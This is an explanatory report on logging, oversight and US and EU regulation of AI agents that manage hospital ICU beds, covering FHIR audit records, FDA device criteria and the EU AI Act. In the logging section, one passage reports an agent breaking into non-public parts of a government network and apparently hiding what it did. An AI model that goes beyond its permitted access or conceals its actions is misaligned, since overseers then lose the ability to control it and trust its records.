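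In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a major revision of the HIPAA Security Rule in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). The revision would require an annual compliance audit, among other changes. HHS estimates that the audit would take an average of two hours per organisation, which would be too short to examine an agent's log in any depth.

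The revision is still a proposal. HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it under "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposed changes. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the new date is a planning estimate and that the existing rule applies in the meantime.

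Two sources could mislead a hospital that checks the rule's status. *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from the EHR Association, the vendors' trade body, uses "proposed 164.312(b)" to refer to encryption because the proposal renumbers the section. In the current rule, 164.312(b) is the audit requirement. The new HIPAA rule in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review from December 2026, amends the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule.

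### AuditEvent and Provenance

FHIR offers a more detailed log structure. Its AuditEvent resource records events such as a login, a search or a change to a booking. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* explains that the record covers who took part, what they used, and when, where and why. It can also include the search parameters and whether the attempt succeeded. In the current release, only a few of these fields are required, chiefly the type of event, the time of recording, a participant and the system that reported the event, so a valid AuditEvent can omit the search parameters. HL7 calls any participant an "agent", including a person, so an "agent" in the log may not be an AI.

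The program that makes a request and the server that answers it should each record an AuditEvent. HL7 expects these duplicate records and considers them useful because a conflict between them can reveal a problem. If the harness has logged a postponement and the server has no matching event, the request probably never arrived.

Servers generally reject requests to change or delete AuditEvents, and the harness's log needs the same protection. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report about an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia in mid-2026. The agent broke into non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

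A Provenance resource describes how an entry in the record was created. According to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, it points to the entry, identifies who or what created it, and can list the information that went into it. The creator can be a device, which includes software. The "onBehalfOf" field identifies whoever delegated the work. For a draft postponement, the creator would be the bed agent and the delegator the manager.

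That field accepts people and organisations but not devices, so it can't show that one AI agent delegated a task to another. The hospital would need a separate Provenance for each step. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a team that already does this with dictation. The team saves the speech-recognition software's output as an entry with its own Provenance, then passes the text to the next AI step.

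Provenance covers only creating and changing entries. If the bed agent advises going ahead with all three operations but writes no entries, its searches leave AuditEvents but no Provenance.

Neither resource has a dedicated field for the prompt. A draft guide, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, shows how to use Provenance and linked resources to record the model's name and version, the prompt, the input data and any human reviewer. A hospital that records these details can find every entry influenced by a prompt version that produced bad advice. But the guide makes them optional. It requires only a label on each entry that AI produced or altered, and the label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether anyone reviewed the entry. A hospital could follow the guide and still have too little information to investigate a mistake.

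The guide also warns that saved prompts may contain patient data, so the log needs as much protection as the record. Health Samurai reported in August that the working group, whose members are almost all unpaid, was aiming for a first official publication. HL7 still marks the draft as unauthorised.

### Tracing a wrongly postponed operation

Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that people come to supervise an agent through its log, because it acts faster than anyone can watch. They note that almost every certified health IT product already logs who accessed which record and when. For an agent, they want the log to link those entries into a sequence.

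Suppose that at 06:10 the manager approves postponing the third operation, and by evening it's clear that the 24-bed unit had room. An ordinary access log might have two relevant lines, one for the agent's search of the ICU's Encounters at 06:00 and one for the changed booking at 06:10. Both are accurate, but they don't help anyone find the mistake. A fuller log would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
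|---|---|
| Versions | Model release 3.1, prompt version 14 |
| Exact query, 06:00 | ICU stays with no departure time |
| Exact result | 22 stays, each with its number |
| Data timestamp | Newest bed movement entered at 05:12 |
| Forecast and uncertainty | 25 patients most likely; 72% chance of more than 24, 15% chance of more than 25 |
| Recommendation | Postpone the third operation |
| Reviewer's decision, 06:10 | Manager approved after seeing the count and forecast |
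| Action taken, 06:10 | Server confirmed the changed booking; patient texted |

An investigator could work through it as follows.

1. She checks the server's AuditEvents and finds that the booking changed only after the manager's approval, so the agent did not act alone.
2. She queries the record as it stands now for patients who were in the unit at 06:00, and gets 21 instead of 22.
3. She compares the two lists. Every stay number appears once, but the agent's list includes a patient who left at 05:40.
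4. She checks whether the extra patient changed the advice. The hospital treats a missing bed as four times as bad as an idle one, so it postpones an operation when the chance of running short exceeds 20%. With one patient fewer and the rest of the forecast unchanged, that chance would have been 15% instead of 72%, and the agent should have recommended going ahead.
5. She looks up when the ward entered the transfer and finds that it was 06:20. The agent's query was correct, but the data were out of date.

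The fourth step depends on the uncertainty saved in the log. If the log contained only "25 patients", she could work out that the corrected forecast was 24, but not whether 24 was safe enough to go ahead.

The fifth step determines what the hospital should fix, because a count of 22 instead of 21 could have several causes, each with a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
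| The query counted a patient twice | A stay number appears twice in the result | Correct the query |
| The model altered the count | The query returned 21, but the forecast received 22 | Let the harness pass the count to the forecast |
| The agent read an old copy of the database | The ward entered the transfer before 06:00, but the result lacks it | Query the live record |
| The ward entered the transfer late | The ward entered the transfer after 06:00 | Count patients at the bedside |

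Suppose the hospital recorded when the patient left but not when the ward entered the transfer. The investigator could still rule out a double count and an altered number, but she couldn't tell whether the ward had entered the transfer late or the agent had read an old copy of the database. Either way, a patient who left at 05:40 would still be on the agent's list at 06:00. The investigator might ask the IT department to fix a database that was working properly, while the ward kept entering transfers late.

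The missing time should be in the server's AuditEvent for the nurse's transfer entry. It would not be in the agent's own log, because the nurse made that entry after the agent had finished. The hospital therefore has to log what staff do as well as what the agent does, and keep the two systems' clocks synchronised.

### An explanation is not a log

The investigator could also ask the agent why it recommended the postponement. It might answer that it had confirmed the census and read the surgeon's note. A model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can be wrong. The investigator can check the server's log to see whether the agent opened the note.

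The hospital should still save any explanation the manager saw, because it may have influenced the approval. But the hospital should label the explanation as the agent's own text and have the harness and the server write the rest of the log.

Even a complete log contains only the model's inputs and outputs, not why the model produced those outputs. An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing one input and rerunning the decision, as Bao and colleagues did by removing single records from their agent's cases. For the postponed operation, she would replace the count of 22 with 21. Since a language model can give different answers to the same input, she would need to run both versions many times. She would also need the original model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

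### A prototype platform

*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) proposes building access control and logging into a single hospital-wide platform. It argues that each department now arranges its own data feeds, access rights and logs, so executives struggle to tell which AI systems exist and where they operate. The surveys of unapproved tools suggest that this complaint is fair.

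Dhar and colleagues' design has one layer that coordinates agents, another that controls access to data, and a third that stores policies as code, meaning rules that software can check automatically. A rule could let the bed agent draft a postponement but block it from approving one. The prototype predicts risk for patients awaiting triage, reorganises workflow and keeps a compliance log. In tests on synthetic hospital data, they report substantial simulated reductions in turnaround times and paperwork. All three authors work for the Indian company Instil-IT, one as chief executive and another as chief operating officer.

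A working prototype shows that an agent's request can pass through a policy check and leave a log entry, but not that the log is complete when something goes wrong. Synthetic data include late transfers only if someone adds them, and simulated time savings depend on the designers' assumptions about how long each task takes. Dhar and colleagues call the prototype "ready-to-deploy", which goes well beyond this evidence.

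Policies stored as code also depend on how a programmer translated the law into rules. HIPAA doesn't list the fields an audit log needs, so the programmer has to choose them. A log entry marked "compliant" means only that an action passed the programmer's rule, which may not match the law.

A hospital could test a logging system by staging failures on a copy of its systems. It could enter one transfer late, duplicate a row in the bed table, freeze the agent's copy of the database and block a booking request. Someone who wasn't told which failures were staged would then try to identify each cause from the logs. If that person can't tell the late transfer from the frozen database, the hospital needs to start saving entry times before the agent handles real bookings.

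## The FDA's line between administrative software, decision support and medical devices

A hospital sets its own permissions and logs for a bed agent. The federal government may also examine the agent, depending largely on whether it meets the definition of a medical device in US law. That definition covers software meant for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. A bed agent may or may not be a device, depending on what data it reads, whom it advises and whether it acts.

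### What Congress excluded

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the device statute. It lists five kinds of software function that are not devices:

- administrative support of a health care facility;
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle;
- electronic patient records that work like a paper chart;
- storing, transferring or displaying test results and other device data;
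- some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about the care of patients.

The administrative exclusion matters most for bed planning. Its examples in the U.S. Code include "appointment schedules, business analytics, information about patient populations, admissions". The list does not mention beds, and its only example of forecasting uses past insurance claims, not clinical records, to predict future use of services. But the list opens with the word "including", so a function can qualify without appearing on it.

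The FDA interprets this exclusion broadly. It notes in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) that it had never treated most of these functions as devices. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online questionnaire for developers, classes software for administrative support as "likely not a device".

The exclusions apply to individual functions rather than whole products. If one agent counts patients and warns that a patient is deteriorating, the FDA can regulate the warning, but not the count, as a device. It may still examine how the count affects the warning.

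The FDA can also bring some excluded software back under the device rules if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish a proposed order, take comments for at least 30 days and then issue a final order. This power covers software for patient records, test results and decision support, but not administrative support. A footnote in the 2019 guidance says this power covers administrative software too, but the statute's list of covered software omits it, and guidance cannot extend a statute. Under a separate clause, the FDA can regulate any software that meets the criteria for Class III, the class for the highest-risk devices. If a bed forecast counts as administrative, the FDA therefore has few ways to step in, even if bad forecasts harm patients.

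### Four criteria for decision support

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the decision-support exclusion. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The exclusion takes software for clinicians out of the device definition only if the software meets all four criteria.

1. **Inputs.** The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements.
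2. **Medical information.** It works with the kind of information that clinicians use in a patient's care, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Support without directing.** It gives a health care professional recommendations, such as a list of options in order of priority, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

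The line between a measurement and a pattern is hard to draw, and the FDA acknowledges that the two lie on a continuum. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry, but it counts a day's series of results from troponin tests, which detect heart damage, as a pattern. Hourly heart rates are also a pattern, even if the software reads them from the EHR. The unclear line is a problem for ICU software because ICU staff and monitors measure almost everything repeatedly.

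For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show when data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. The bed agent could do this partly by showing when staff last entered a bed movement.

General facts about software are not enough to keep it from being classed as a device. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It is still a device, partly because it does not show doctors which variables influenced its advice. This requirement is especially hard to meet with a language model because its explanations are unreliable. A developer could avoid the problem by using a conventional program with visible rules to produce the recommendation.

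### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Software that gives one specific answer instead of several options fails the third criterion. Under the January guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without any change in the law.

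The FDA illustrates the limits with pairs of similar products.

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart and circulatory problems | Predicts such a problem within the next 24 hours |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Picks one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt more intensive care at once |

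In each pair, the main difference is urgency. In a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the FDA had removed urgency from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. Urgent software gains little from the change because it still fails the fourth criterion, and the agency's tolerance for single recommendations covers only a failure of the third.

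The FDA's reasoning rests on automation bias. The agency argues that this bias gets stronger in an emergency, when a clinician has no time to consider other information, and cites a 2004 conference paper. The evidence on time pressure from *Stuck on Suggestions* is more mixed, and the clinicians in Bao's study agreed with wrong predictions even without a time limit. The fourth criterion requires software to allow a proper review, but software can meet it even if reviewers rarely catch its mistakes.

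The guidance sets no cutoff in hours for a time-critical decision. A 24-hour prediction counts as time-critical, but a 90-day one does not. Software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care also counts as time-critical, although that decision may allow more than a few minutes' thought.

### Four versions of the bed agent

None of the FDA's examples is a bed agent, so any classification has to argue from the statute and from similar products.

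| What the agent does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Forecasts the total demand for ICU beds | Not a device |
| Ranks named patients for transfer out of the ICU, for a clinician to consider | Not a device, if its inputs and timing meet the criteria |
| Predicts from streaming vital signs who will need intensive care within hours | Device |
| Postpones an operation or orders a transfer itself | Probably a device if it chooses the patient |

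An agent that forecasts total demand gives the manager a figure, such as 25 patients by evening, without naming any of them. Planning for admissions is administrative work, and Congress listed admissions in the exclusion for administrative software. But the forecast may not be entirely administrative. The London surgical forecast, for example, adds up individual patients' chances of going to intensive care. If the screen also displays those individual figures, an anaesthetist could use them to decide where a patient should recover, and that function would need a separate exclusion.

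The FDA treats managing a laboratory's workflow as an administrative function, but analysing data from a medical device to flag an abnormal value as a device function. By analogy, the developer of a bed forecast can strengthen its case that the software is administrative by showing the manager only the total number of beds needed.

One agent ranks the unit's 22 patients by how ready they seem for transfer and gives the list to an ICU doctor. The FDA accepts prioritised lists that a clinician can weigh, so there is a good argument that this agent is decision support and not a device. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lists in the FDA's examples rank treatments or tests for one patient, while this agent ranks patients against each other.

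The premise that an agent can rank ICU patients well without analysing patterns is more doubtful, because doctors judge whether someone can leave partly from trends in breathing, blood pressure and oxygen. An agent that reads only clinicians' notes and isolated test results might meet the first criterion, but it would lack some of the best evidence about who can leave safely. The criterion therefore gives developers a reason to leave out useful data.

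Timing could also change the classification. At 06:00, the doctor may have several hours to review the list. If a patient with septic shock needs a bed at 15:00, the doctor may have only minutes, and software meant for that situation would probably fail the fourth criterion. An agent that names a single patient to move would often fall outside the FDA's tolerance for single recommendations, which applies only if no other choice is clinically appropriate. In a unit of 22, two or three patients could often reasonably be moved.

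**Software that predicts who will need intensive care** is the clearest case of a medical device. The FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration and alert a clinician. According to the guidance, this software fails all four criteria. ICUGuardian, a research system that reassesses ICU patients every hour, would probably also be a device if a company sold it.

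A developer might reply that its predictions are for bed planning, not treatment. Unlike the decision-support exclusion, the administrative exclusion does not restrict inputs, so a program that used the same vital signs to predict the number of emergency admissions, without naming anyone, might still be administrative. The argument fails once the program names a patient, because a doctor who learns that someone will need intensive care within hours would not treat that as planning information.

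An agent that postpones an operation or orders a transfer without a clinician's approval cannot use the decision-support exclusion, because it leaves no recommendation for a clinician to review. It is a device only if it also meets the basic definition of one. The case for this is strong for transfers, because the FDA lists as a device a program that indicates whether to send a stroke patient to a major stroke centre, and an agent that orders the transfer does more than indicate.

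It is less clear that postponing an operation is a decision about treatment. The administrative exclusion lists appointment schedules, so a developer could say that the agent merely changes a booking. That description is fair if a surgeon has already decided which patient will wait, but not if the agent chooses, because it then has to judge whose treatment can safely be delayed.

If the postponement takes effect only when somebody signs it, the agent is again making a recommendation. The decision-support exclusion may cover that recommendation, depending partly on who signs.

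### When the bed manager has no clinical licence

The decision-support exclusion covers only recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. A registered nurse who manages beds therefore qualifies, but a manager with no clinical licence does not.

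Who uses the software makes no difference to the forecast of total demand, because the administrative exclusion sets no conditions about the user. The early-warning agent is a device no matter who reads its alerts. The user could, however, determine whether the patient ranking is a device. If the developer intends it for unlicensed managers, it loses the decision-support exclusion. The developer could then claim the administrative exclusion, since assigning beds is a bed manager's job, but a list based on how sick patients are is hard to describe as administration.

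The guidance states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, but it does not discuss unlicensed hospital staff. A cautious developer would send the total to the bed manager and the ranking to an ICU doctor. The hospital then has to keep the ranking off the manager's screen, because showing it there would mean using the software for someone the developer did not intend.

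The guidance is not binding on the FDA or developers. A developer can take a different approach if it satisfies the statute, and the FDA can change its interpretation, as it did this year when it replaced its 2022 guidance. The statute is binding, so its wording on admissions protects the forecasting agent more firmly than the FDA's tolerance protects an agent that makes a single recommendation.

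### The August 2026 discussion paper

These classifications depend on an agent doing one fixed job, but an agent that uses a language model can go from forecasting to acting within three requests. For example, a manager can ask it how many beds will be free, then which patients could leave, and then ask it to arrange the transfers.

On 18 August, the FDA discussed this kind of software in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy, and the agency states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance". The agency also leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The January guidance on decision support is unchanged, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

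The paper's central idea is to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently a function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. An ICU bed agent could operate at any of these levels.

| Position | Bed agent |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | Forecasts 23 patients by evening |
| Gives information that directs an action | Warns that a named patient needs an ICU bed now |
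| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Postpones an operation after a doctor approves |
| Acts with full autonomy | Postpones it with no approval |

The other factor is how much harm an error would do. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if a clinician supervises both equally closely. The FDA also regards both overestimating and underestimating urgency as harmful when software advises on how soon someone needs care. The same reasoning applies to a bed agent.

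A hospital could not use the axes to determine whether its agent is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA leaves this question open and does not say how much evidence each position would require or how the positions relate to the three existing device classes. Crowell & Moring still advises companies to reconsider any product they had assumed the FDA does not regulate, including administrative tools that also produce clinical content. That is sensible preparation, but the discussion paper changes no policy, so it does not make an administrative forecast a device.

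The FDA is considering a competency assessment modelled on the way doctors qualify. The developer would first run the product through benchmarks and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, including calibration, consistency over repeated runs and resistance to malicious instructions. One element, which applies only to agents, tests whether they plan safely, notice when a tool has failed and wait for a person's approval before an irreversible action. An agent should fail this test if, without waiting for approval, it texts a patient that their operation is cancelled.

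The test would apply to the finished product rather than the language model alone. This is the right choice for hospital agents, because the same model's accuracy in FHIR-AgentBench depended heavily on the tools around it. Confirmation could range from a test on old records to a prospective clinical study. Shadow deployment, the FDA's term for silent running, falls between the two.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the methods reasonable but sees them as familiar verification and validation under new names. She also objects that the paper does not explain how a developer should first set the requirements that determine the pass marks. This is the hard part for a bed agent, because a benchmark can count wrongly postponed operations, but somebody has to decide how many are acceptable.

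Generative AI products can change after approval, sometimes because another company has updated the underlying model. The FDA suggests monitoring them by repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument has some merit, but patients bear the consequences of any failure that monitoring finds late, and some failures, such as a wrongly refused transfer, leave little trace. Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade in practice, because in her experience the agency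 has been reluctant to do so even for the devices where earlier guidance allowed it.

A developer could also get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes how it intends to modify the product. This works for changes the developer makes itself, but the FDA asks how developers should detect updates by the maker of the underlying model. Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed set of questions to detect unannounced changes. A bed agent's developer could do this every night with census questions, although this would reveal only changes that affect the answers to those questions.

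The FDA asks whether AI agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they take several steps on their own, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to review what they do. It proposes no separate framework and acknowledges that some agents may not be medical devices. It also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do part of the monitoring. In the 24-bed unit, a supervisory agent that relied on the same bed records as the agent it monitors would also miss the late transfer.

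### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The comments came from patients, care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' association, wants oversight to depend on risk, with rules that protect patients and still support responsible innovation. Gleeson (2026), in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*, reports that the AMA released its own governance framework for agentic AI in October.

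*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a hospital can hardly investigate. It is much less persuasive for the patient who left at 05:40, because the developer cannot know that a ward enters its transfers 40 minutes late, while the hospital can find out. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals, and a bed agent would need monitoring by all three.

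The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants to limit how the FDA uses them. It argues that the agency should first decide whether a function is a device under section 520(o), and only then use the axes to decide how much evidence to ask for. Otherwise, it says, the grid could become a new classification system that Congress never approved. That order follows the statute, and the developer of an administrative bed forecast would not have to prove a low risk score.

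The Chamber also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might place the same product at different points on the grid. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. Under existing law, a developer can already move a prediction from device to administrative software by hiding the patients' names, even if the calculation is the same and just as likely to be wrong.

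The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". The uneven results across tasks in HealthAgentBench support this preference. The Chamber and the FDA may disagree less than it seems, because the FDA would also choose benchmarks according to a product's intended use.

Covington expects that companies might wait several months to several years for formal rules. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the paper will inform future guidance, which leaves the timetable for the coming year open. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Until formal rules arrive, individual clearances set the precedents.

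Few regulated devices use generative AI so far. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics points to one clearance, in December 2025, for an UpDoc product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. These accounts may both be right, since a cleared product is not necessarily on sale. In UpDoc's product, the model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions, an arrangement that would also suit an ICU bed agent.

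A developer who is unsure how the FDA would classify a ranking tool can ask the agency about that product by email instead of waiting for new guidance. It helps to include the details that determine the classification: whether the tool reads repeated vital signs, whether its users hold a clinical licence, and how long they have to check the list before a patient moves.

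## Other duties on hospitals and developers in the United States and Europe

A forecast of total ICU demand is probably not a medical device under US law, so the FDA has little authority over it. HIPAA requires the hospital to log the agent's access to patient records, but not to check whether the forecast is right. Two other federal rules are more relevant. One requires developers to disclose how they built and tested a predictive tool, but HHS has repealed that requirement effective 28 December 2026. The other forbids hospitals to discriminate through tools that support clinical decisions, but a bed forecast may not be such a tool. The European Union's AI Act is far more detailed, but its main duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and may never apply to a simple forecast.

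### A disclosure rule in its last weeks

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added requirements for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines these as technology that supports decisions using models that learn relationships from training or example data. The definition has no exception for administrative uses, so it fits a bed forecast trained on past admissions.

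Developers had to give hospitals 31 facts about each predictive tool. The list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) includes

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use, and the situations in which nobody should use it;
- which patients the training data included, and how well they represent different groups;
- whether the tool uses race, sex, age and similar facts as inputs;
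- how valid and how fair its output is, in the developer's test data and elsewhere.

Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of each tool, including risks to fairness and safety.

For several items on the list, including validity and fairness in the hospital's own data, a developer could comply with HTI-1 by stating that the information was not available. The duties also covered only tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified software. If a hospital built its own bed agent or bought one from another company, the record system had to provide fields for the same facts, but HTI-1 did not require anyone to fill them in. HIMSS notes that HTI-1 also did not cover a tool based on fixed rules, rather than a trained model, if it started an action without the user's knowledge. For example, HTI-1 could cover a fixed-rule alert that advised a manager to postpone an operation,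 but not fixed-rule software that postponed it without the manager's knowledge.

ONC has now withdrawn most of this. It first proposed to cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version, HTI-5, cuts 14 and revises seven, but it removes the requirements for predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists these as the disclosures, the risk management and the duty to keep both up to date. HHS published the rule on 28 October, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO. The old duties formally apply until then, though developers have little reason to improve disclosures they can soon delete.

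Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the repeal, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal. The first reason is true but irrelevant because, as some commenters objected, the disclosures were mainly meant for the teams that choose and oversee a hospital's software. The third reason does not hold for bed forecasts, because the FDA does not treat them as devices.

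In the same rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it intends the programme to give priority to FHIR connections that "move beyond read-only interactions", and it mentions the Model Context Protocol as a standard that could work alongside FHIR. Write access may therefore become a routine feature of certified software soon after developers stop having to explain the predictions that an agent acts on.

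### Does the non-discrimination rule cover beds?

The second American rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to hospitals that receive federal money, as nearly all do through Medicare and Medicaid. It has three parts (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

1. A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses that take any of those characteristics as an input.
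3. For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties have applied since May 2025. All three apply whether or not a tool is a medical device or uses AI, so they also cover paper scoring sheets.

Whether these duties apply to a bed agent depends on how the rule defines the tools it covers. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines them as anything a hospital uses "to support clinical decision-making". The history of the rule favours a broad reading. The National Law Review traces it to concerns about bias in states' crisis standards of care during the pandemic, which are plans for rationing treatment when there is not enough for everyone. Deciding who gets an ICU bed is a central example of such rationing. When HHS explained the rule in 2024, it also included allocating resources to patients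 among the intended uses, but it excluded tools for scheduling patients and staff that have nothing to do with clinical decisions.

An agent that picks which patient gets the last bed is therefore almost certainly covered. One that only predicts 25 patients by evening looks more like a staffing tool. The case is harder when a manager reads that forecast and postpones the third operation, because the forecast has then affected a particular patient's treatment even though it didn't identify any patient. A hospital would be wise to treat that forecast as covered, but HHS could reasonably disagree.

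### Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is the clearest American statement that hospitals should check administrative AI, but it has no legal force. It covers tools for scheduling and hospital operations as well as clinical ones. The two organizations ask hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, test tools on local data, look for bias, monitor performance after launch and report safety problems confidentially.

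The guidance is voluntary, and when it came out, a hospital could ignore it without risking its accreditation. The two organisations also announced an optional certification. Hospitals would find the guidance hard to refuse if it became an accreditation standard, because Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions.

### When Europe treats a hospital agent as high-risk

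The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A hospital agent can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

**Medical device law.** In the EU, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. European law defines a device by its medical purpose, which includes predicting disease as well as treating it. Software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher, which requires the outside assessment. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose recommendations a clinician can review independently. A tool that ranks ICU patients by readiness to leave could therefore fall outside device rules in the United States but be high-risk in the EU.

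**Emergency triage.** Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device. One entry covers systems for handling emergency calls and dispatching ambulances, and includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An agent that sorts emergency patients by urgency to decide who gets the last bed fits that description well. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and ranking patients by their health is profiling.

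A forecast of total demand seems to fall outside both routes. It has no medical purpose for an individual patient, and guidance from the EU's device regulators treats hospital systems for admissions and appointments as ordinary software. It also does not triage patients. Another entry in Annex III covers public authorities that use AI to decide who is eligible for services such as health care, but predicting how many beds a unit needs does not determine eligibility.

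An amendment in force since July 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved the start dates. The original dates were August 2026 for the triage route and August 2027 for the device route.

| What the bed agent does | Likely route | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts total demand | Neither | Never, unless its use changes |
| Ranks ICU patients for transfer out | Medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
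| Predicts from vital signs who will need intensive care | Medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Sorts emergency patients for the last bed | Emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |

An agent that falls under both routes would, on a plain reading, have to comply by the earlier date. Medical device law already applies, so the delay does not let anyone sell an unassessed device. The Act also exempts most systems that were on the market before their start date, until the developer significantly changes their design. Older systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

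The "unless" in the first row matters because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The developer sets that purpose, but a hospital that changes it can take on the developer's duties. For example, a hospital that buys a forecast of total demand and connects it to an agent that ranks emergency patients has made a triage system, and the law treats the hospital as that system's developer.

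### What the high-risk duties involve

The Act divides duties between the developer (the "provider") and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer").

| Subject | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health and rights for as long as the product is in use; test it against measures set in advance | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous |
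| Logging | Build in automatic records of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to do so |
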